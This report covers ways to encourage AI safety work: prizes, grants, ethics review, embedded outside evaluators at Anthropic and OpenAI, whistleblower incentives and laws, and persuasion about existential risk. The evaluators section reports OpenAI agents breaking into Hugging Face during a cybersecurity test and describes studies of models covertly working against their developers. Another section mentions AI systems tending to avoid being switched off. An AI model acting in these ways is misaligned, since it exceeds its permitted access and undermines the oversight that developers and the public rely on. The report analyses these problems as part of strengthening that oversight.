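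Prizes can reach people whom a funder would not have thought of. *The efficiency of prizes* describes a study of InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems that their own laboratories have mostly failed to solve. Outsiders solved nearly 30% of them. According to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, contests are most useful when a funder can't easily identify good candidates, but a prize for reaching a fixed goal needs a very clear definition of success. That is a problem for AI safety, where nobody has a test that would prove a model honest, though a contest with a deadline and judges avoids it.

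The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest of this kind in 2022, asking for ways to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal, which is far less than Myers's $1 million a year. But an entrant can write a proposal in a few days and then go back to their usual work. A prize also requires people to work with no guarantee of payment, so it favours those with time to spare.

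Free computing time mainly increases researchers' opportunity to do safety work. It helps a professor who already wants to test a safety method on a large model but can't afford to. A professor with no interest in safety has little reason to apply, unless they can also use the computing time for other projects. Computing grants therefore probably enlarge safety projects more often than they draw new researchers into safety.

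### Box-ticking and relabelling

Critics of ethics conditions expect researchers to write whatever gets the money released. One engineer who went through several rounds of the Stanford review said it had come to feel like "busy work", because the panel's questions were never going to change the design. Statements at AI conferences have the same problem.

The Stanford review has a better defence than the conferences do, because someone reads the statement and replies. Another engineer recalled the team spending two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. This works only while the panel has time to read carefully. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that if there were hundreds of proposals, staff or junior researchers could do a first sort, which they expect would halve the faculty's load. But applicants may care less about embarrassing themselves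 in front of these reviewers.

The panel's record of supporting every project is also a weakness, since applicants will eventually notice it. At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, 11 agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them strongly preferred to try further discussion first. Others worried about academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues answer that researchers can still seek funding elsewhere. They can, but this also lets a determined researcher avoid the review, and the answer gets weaker as more funders adopt similar conditions.

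When funders offer money for new topics, researchers may evade the change in a different way, by describing their existing work in the funder's vocabulary. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined economics papers written after the US government began targeting certain terms in federal grant documents. Among economists more exposed to federal funding, use of the listed environmental terms fell, but research on the environment did not clearly decline. The estimates are imprecise, and these economists were avoiding a threat rather than pursuing a reward. Still, if economists can keep studying a topic while avoiding its name, AI researchers can presumably add the word "safety" to projects they had already planned.

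Myers found that it took a fourfold increase in funding to make biomedical scientists apply for targeted grants, which suggests that they couldn't win them just by rewording their old proposals. NIH reviewers presumably notice when a project doesn't fit the call. Reviewers of AI safety proposals have a harder job, because experts disagree about what counts as safety research, and could disagree, for instance, about work on making image classifiers more reliable. A funder can guard against relabelled projects by asking for particular experiments and comparing the proposal with the applicant's recent papers.

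### Companies that need no grant

Companies that pay for their own research can ignore both kinds of incentive. This is a serious limitation, since companies build the most capable AI systems.

Some companies have created their own review bodies. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists an ethics programme at Microsoft Research, founded in 2013, and a committee at Google DeepMind, founded in 2019, alongside Stanford's panel. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make other resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns, depend on this kind of review. An internal committee would then have much the same power over projects as the Stanford panel has over grants. But the company's leaders would still control the committee and could drop the rule if it delayed an important product.

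Outside funders can influence companies indirectly, because companies hire from universities and use methods that academics publish. A doctoral student who takes up safety research because of a grant may later use those skills at a leading laboratory. Governments can influence companies more directly by attaching conditions to contracts and subsidies, at least when companies want them.

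## Advisers and evaluators who work alongside researchers

Funders question researchers before a project starts, and conference reviewers see it when it is nearly over. In between, researchers make many of the choices that affect how dangerous the project is, such as which dataset to use, whether to drop a test to save time, and how much freedom to give an AI agent. An adviser or evaluator who is present for these choices can raise a concern while the project is still easy to change.

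Someone who works alongside researchers can be an adviser, who helps them think, or an evaluator, who also reports to outsiders. A tool such as a questionnaire or a structured workshop can do some of an adviser's work at a much lower cost.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, developed the best-known programme of this kind, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). It grew out of about three years Fisher spent in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado in the 2000s. From 2009, STIR used funding from the US National Science Foundation to place doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities in about 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia, typically for 12 weeks each.

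The visiting scholar watches the work and talks regularly with individual researchers about a decision they are facing. The conversation follows four headings. The answers below are an invented example for an engineer setting up a test of an AI agent that writes code.

| Heading | What the scholar asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | What are you deciding? | Whether the agent can use the open internet during the test |
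| Considerations | What bears on the choice? | The agent has to look up documentation, and the results are due on Friday |
| Alternatives | What else could you do? | Give the agent a saved copy of the documentation |
| Outcomes | What might follow, and for whom? | With open access, the agent could get into other people's computers |

The scholar asks questions and leaves the decision to the researcher.

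Fisher and his collaborators reported that some researchers changed their safety and waste-disposal practices after these conversations. Others got new technical ideas, including some for making nanoparticles.

To decide whether the conversations had caused a change, the visitors interviewed researchers before and after the visit and kept notes on how each decision developed. They distinguished social concerns that already influenced a researcher without the researcher noticing, concerns the researcher had become aware of, and concerns the researcher deliberately acted on. If a chemist never mentioned waste in the early meetings, began to discuss it under the "outcomes" heading, and then changed how the laboratory disposed of it, the visitor had some reason to attribute the change to the conversations.

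The notes are better evidence than a questionnaire at the end because they show when an idea first came up. But the visitor both delivered the intervention and measured its effects, and laboratories that agree to host a philosopher for 12 weeks are probably more open to change than most. A safety inspection in the same month could also have prompted the chemist's change. The case histories show that such changes are possible, but not how often a visit produces one or how long it lasts.

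Having a visitor spend 12 weeks with a handful of people takes a lot of time per person reached, so it makes most sense where a few researchers make decisions with large consequences, as they do at a leading AI company.

### Tools for foreseeing harm

Computer scientists seldom have a visitor to question them about their research. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers for *"That's important, but..."*. Most thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work but rarely did so, mainly because they had no formal process for it and were under pressure to publish quickly. These barriers mostly reflect a lack of opportunity, so a lecture would not remove them.

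Companies add pressures of their own. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers from several companies and found four influences on whether they thought about harm:

- their relationship with the teams that turn research into products
- a company culture that puts innovation and speed first
- misconceptions about what societal impact means
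- a lack of support for assessing it

The 25 researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment then helped to design a template for assessing a project's impact. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried it for a week, which revealed strengths and limitations. Interns have little say over what a company builds, however, and a week is too short to show whether they designed later projects differently. A template can correct a misconception and give researchers a process to follow, but it can't slow down a release schedule. Deng and colleagues present their template as something researchers can use now, while larger reforms proceed slowly.

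Some companies already sell software that uses AI to suggest risks, without good evidence that it improves an assessment. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on five workshops with 28 people to design this kind of AI assistance, then ten with 54 people to compare teams that had it with teams that did not.

Teams listed the possible effects of an AI system, sorted them into groups, and proposed safeguards. Some used a "futures wheel", starting from a trend (here, the system becoming common) and working outward through three rings of consequences, each following from the last. Others filled in an "empathy map" of what one affected person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. The control condition was a blank canvas.

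The systems were a chatbot companion and a medical system for allocating donated kidneys. AI assistance improved the quality of the chatbot assessment and participants' experience of doing it, but did little for the quality of the kidney assessment. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may help less where a task needs deep expertise. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the reason. Participants used the AI less while thinking up effects than while sorting them and choosing safeguards, and they preferred to decide for themselves when to consult it.

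The outcomes were the quality of the ideas and the participants' opinions of the session. A team can produce an excellent list of harms and still build the same product. To test whether the workshop changes what teams build, a company could give it to a random half of its new projects and check six months later which projects had adopted any of the safeguards.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

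Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show what a model does inside the company before release, or whether anyone there is monitoring it properly.

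In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic was the first to act, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun work under the new arrangement. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details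 of model architecture. METR can comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it thinks they are justified.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

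| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
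| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Saved versions of the model, plus training and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected tests | One report, with redactions and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

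Under the terms, OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves which of its staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, including those it can't publish, to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

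Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

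### How their presence could change what staff do

Staff may take more care if they know that an outsider can read their test results. A manager who is tempted to overlook a failed test has to consider how that decision would look in a published report. This gives staff a reason to be careful even if the evaluators never find anything. However, staff may also stop writing things down and discuss awkward results in person instead.

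Evaluators also give a worried engineer someone to talk to outside the chain of command. At Anthropic, an engineer can approach METR's staff much as they would a colleague. But at OpenAI, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who fears their manager is unlikely to start a conversation on those terms, whatever legal protection they have.

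Finally, evaluators can give advice early. Someone who notices during training that a reward encourages cheating can suggest changing the reward, which is far easier than repairing the finished model. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is closest to this, since OpenAI's researchers are supposed to use Goodfire's findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That may be fine for an adviser, but readers should probably give less weight to Goodfire's public verdicts, because evaluators who helped design a safeguard will find it harder to call the safeguard inadequate.

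### How it could fail

Evaluators can become too close to the company they are assessing, a problem known as capture. A month before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not be one. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compared this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objected that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

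METR's first reports give some evidence both for and against the concern that evaluators are captured by the companies they work with. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about.

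Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these reports, which is far broader than the narrow categories it described in October. METR did publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

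Narrow scope is a more serious problem at OpenAI. An assessor who examines one training run can't vouch for the next one, and Transluce can't publish results on the internal models that Apollo argues may pose some of the worst risks. Apollo also warns, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The published terms don't require either company to act on a finding.

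Even a well-placed evaluator may not know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. On this view, it is too early to talk of "auditing", and evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can so that other researchers can argue about it. Heavy redaction therefore does more harm than it would in a field with agreed tests.

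### What evidence there is

METR's reports assess Anthropic's models and its claims about risk, but do not measure whether METR's presence changed how Anthropic's staff behave. The OpenAI pilots are too recent to have shown anything.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and the evidence on bank supervision is better. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own district. The banks that got extra attention held less risky loans and did not grow more slowly.

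This is encouraging, but bank examiners can legally force a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish and persuade. Even legal powers don't prevent capture. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, criticised its supervisors for deferring too much to the banks.

An AI company could test the effect on its own staff by introducing evaluators to its research teams in random order over a year. The teams still waiting for an evaluator would serve as the control group. The company could count how many dangerous results each team reported and how many days passed before someone acted on them. If the evaluators help, reports should rise at first, so the company would be wrong to treat an early increase as a sign of failure. A trial with only 20 or 30 teams that talk to one another would detect only large effects.

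## Protecting and paying people who report dangers

Evaluators working inside an AI company may still miss a danger that an employee already knows about. The target behaviour here is for employees to report serious risks to someone who can act on them, such as a director or a regulator.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what the signatories feared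 was legal.

### The decision to report

An employee who weighed only costs and benefits would report a danger if

a × V + w × R > t × L

where a is the chance that someone acts on the report, V is the value the employee places on that, w is the chance of a reward and R is its size. On the other side, t is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose an engineer would give up $500,000 to see a danger fixed and thinks a report has a 20% chance of getting it fixed. The expected benefit of reporting is $100,000. But the engineer thinks reporting also carries a 50% chance of losing $1 million in salary and shares, an expected cost of $500,000, and so keeps quiet.

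The table shows the effects of three measures, again with invented numbers. Legal protection lets the engineer recover 60% of the loss on average. Anonymity cuts the chance of retaliation to 10%, but also cuts the chance of action to 15%, because investigators can't easily ask follow-up questions. Payment offers a 10% chance of $2 million, which is a fifth of a $10 million fine.

| Measure | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does the engineer report? |
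|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Protection | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Anonymity | $75,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Payment | $300,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Protection and anonymity | $75,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Protection and payment | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

No single measure is enough to persuade this engineer to report, although any of them might persuade someone with less to lose. The value of the payment also depends heavily on the size of the fine. California's AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 10% chance of receiving a fifth of the fine is worth at most $20,000.

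Designers of whistleblower schemes can easily overlook a, the chance that someone acts. If the engineer's trust in the regulator raised a from 20% to 60%, the expected benefit would rise by $200,000, as much as the payment adds.

### Loyalty, doubt and waiting for others

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. Social pressure, such as a workplace culture hostile to reporting, was a deterrent in at least 47% of cases, fear of retaliation in at least 43%, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral motives, often alongside others.

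Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the famous whistleblowing cases in the sample (the range reflects missing information). This probably overstates the risk of an ordinary report, because a case doesn't become famous when a manager quietly fixes the problem. The sample also excludes people who kept quiet, so it can't show which obstacle stops the most people from reporting.

The formula assumes that the engineer knows there is a danger to report. With AI, an engineer may have seen only an odd test result that colleagues explain away, and a false alarm would be embarrassing. Money does little to resolve this doubt. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office include an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

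Employees may also wait for someone else to report, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n engineers know of the same danger and each has the benefit and cost in the table's row for protection and anonymity. Any of them would report if they were the only witness, but each would rather a colleague did it. If they all reason alike and can't coordinate, each reports with a probability p at which reporting and waiting are equally attractive:

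(1 − p)^(n − 1) = cost / benefit = 40,000 / 75,000

With two engineers, the chance that nobody reports the danger is 28%. With ten, each has only about a 7% chance of reporting it, and the chance that nobody does rises to 50%. A reward gives each engineer less reason to wait for a colleague to report, because those who stay silent can't claim it.

### Experiments on rewards

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a laboratory experiment in which employees of an imaginary firm could report law-breaking that benefited the firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made them significantly more likely to report and did not substantially displace their other motives. The chance that members of the public would judge the whistleblower increased reporting when the public knew about the harm and reduced it when the public did not. If this result carries over to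 AI, publicity may discourage people from reporting technical dangers that outsiders don't yet understand.

In another laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that whistleblowing increased in response to rewards, fines for insiders who stayed silent, and even a simple command to report. Fines had the strongest effect. Participants harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who profited from it or were unaffected. This is discouraging for AI companies, where many employees own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed.

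The clearest case of payment backfiring is a field experiment in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, in which Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on colleagues' attendance. Among employees who saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, offering a reward lowered the share who reported an absence from 15% to 10%. Among those who were assured that the reports would go no further, the reward raised it from 6% to 12%. Employees seem to have disliked being paid to harm a colleague.

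Paying AI engineers who report dangerous models may be less likely to backfire, because they are usually accusing a company rather than a colleague. But in a small research team, everyone may know whose decision the report criticises.

### Cash for information in the United States

The best evidence on large rewards comes from the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied a natural experiment in which appeals-court decisions increased whistleblowers' financial incentives.

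Larger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also spent longer investigating, it joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, both shares should have fallen.

A 2019 version of the study, by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, offers critics some support. Only 30% of the cases ended in a settlement, and only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the government. But employees were less likely to report internally at poorly governed firms, which were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so going straight to the government was often sensible.

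Whistleblowers under the Act can expect about $140,000, according to the team's summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* That may make up for many employees' lost income, but Kokotajlo stood to lose 14 times as much.

Rewards also create a lot of work for regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their tips lead to. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers. Awards often come years after the tip, so these numbers don't give a success rate, but most tips earn nothing. Critics say the team of 30 to 50 employees that sorts the tips is far too small. An AI regulator with too few staff would leave good reports unread and lose the trust of the people who sent them.

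A company may behave better if it expects employees to report wrongdoing, so counting reports misses part of the benefit. According to Chicago Booth, research by the accounting scholar Heemin Lee found that whistleblower programmes with rewards can help deter fraud.

### The AI rules in late 2026

California has a whistleblower law written for AI companies, Congress is considering one, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower protection to breaches of its AI Act. The first two rows of the table are based on the official texts of *California SB 53* (2025) and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

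| Rule | Who it covers | What they can report | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Court orders and legal fees, on top of existing state remedies |
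| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Compensation and other relief under national law |

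None of the three offers a reward.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An engineer who has found a worrying flaw can't reasonably be expected to estimate how many people it could kill.

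SB 53 also leaves unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts could read the definition to cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Employees who aren't covered can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a legal violation, including a breach of SB 53, but contractors generally can't. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial to a company with revenue above $500 million.

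The law's rules on proof protect employees better. An employee who is dismissed, for example, needs to show only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

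SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This could raise *a* in the formula, since directors can't easily claim ignorance. However, LawAI points out that employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch could lose their anonymity and have no legal claim if the company retaliates.

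The federal bill covers more people and has no minimum death toll. It also prevents people from signing away these rights by contract. In June 2026, two senators offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but it has not become law.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a company could point to any token response and claim the employee had no protection. The objection is reasonable but somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects employees who reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that the response was inadequate.

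Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover employees of outside evaluators and to protect foreign workers' visas. Another gap is that the bill might not compensate people for unvested shares, which they would have received by staying longer. Suppose a company fires an engineer on $400,000 a year, who spends a year out of work and loses $2 million in unvested shares. Double back pay would cover $800,000 of the $2.4 million loss, but case law on unvested shares is unsettled, so the engineer could win the case and still be $1.6 million worse off.

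In the EU, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. This is slow for a report about a model due for release within a week. The Directive's protection did not automatically apply to AI Act reports until August 2026, so people who reported earlier had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

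New York may offer AI workers broader protection than California because its general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of danger to even one person. In September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through an online portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

### Whether AI employees use and trust the channels

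No official figures are available yet on how often people use these reporting channels. California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of SB 53 reports in 2027, and the AI Office does not appear to have released any numbers. Even good figures will be hard to interpret, since a low number of reports could mean that companies were careful or that employees were afraid to report.

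There are no published survey results on whether AI employees know about these channels or trust them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, has been working with Coventry University to survey staff at six leading developers.

The available evidence is a handful of interviews. In *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI reported that many insiders did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", which would be hard to prove in court. AIWI campaigns on this issue and gives no percentages, so we can conclude from the interviews that such distrust exists, but not how common it is. Of the six companies, only OpenAI had published its policy at the time. Its reporting channel ran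 through its legal team, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that this team would also have to defend the company.

Some insiders go to journalists instead. AIWI has collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which people at AI and technology companies disclosed concerns anonymously through the press. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to journalists. Anonymous sources also risk being identified. In one of these cases, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team was using a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email to work out who could have leaked information.

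## Changing AI researchers' beliefs about severe risks

An engineer who thinks a dangerous AI system is harmless won't report it, even if the law protects whistleblowers. People who worry about AI have therefore used talks, essays and private conversations to try to change what researchers believe about severe risks, such as AI causing human extinction or permanently taking control of the future from people.

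An argument about severe risks reduces those risks only if researchers hear it, accept it, conclude that it affects their own choices, and then do different work. A professor of machine learning may accept the argument but expect someone else to deal with the problem, or may want to help but not know what to work on. Most of the evidence is about the step from hearing the argument to accepting it.

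### What AI researchers already think

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. There were 111 responses. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Many researchers evidently already accept that they should be concerned, so repeating this to them is unlikely to change much.

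Only 21% of respondents knew the theory behind the concern, "instrumental convergence", well or fairly well. The theory is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

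The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry about AI risk as part of their work, so they could produce much of the correlation by themselves. 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them had met the idea without learning its name.

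### A short reading and an evening talk

Field's survey included a small randomised trial. The survey software gave each participant one of four short texts, and participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Three texts were warnings: an excerpt by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy about several technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control text was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction.

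Concern rose slightly after the readings, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Field thinks the small shifts reflect worldviews that are hard to change, but the trial was too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, the difference between two groups' final answers has a margin of error of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after narrows the margin, but the trial could still have missed a modest effect.

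A longer and livelier event did coincide with a change. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

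Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 people gave to a questionnaire before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, and those who did were mostly newer to the subject.

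| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, since people who know a subject well have already heard most of the arguments. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers left more worried than the self-described experts. The last row could easily be due to chance, because only two experts changed their answers.

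The survey had no comparison group, and one of the two people running it was the speaker whose case it tested. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, perhaps because the event had not impressed them. The audience was also very different from the AI profession. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and the average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The event is decent evidence that an hour of discussion can change the views of interested members of the public, but it is little evidence of how sceptical engineers who would never have bought the book would respond.

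### Months of argument between specialists and forecasters

A few months might be enough to persuade people who know the subject, even if an hour is too short. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were specialists in AI and other global dangers or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They exchanged arguments online for four months and could earn money by persuading others.

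The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

Participants who commented online on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* partly blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. Another doubted that written comment threads could change minds on such complicated topics. About half the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

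The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 that dealt with many of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics read a set of essays making the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

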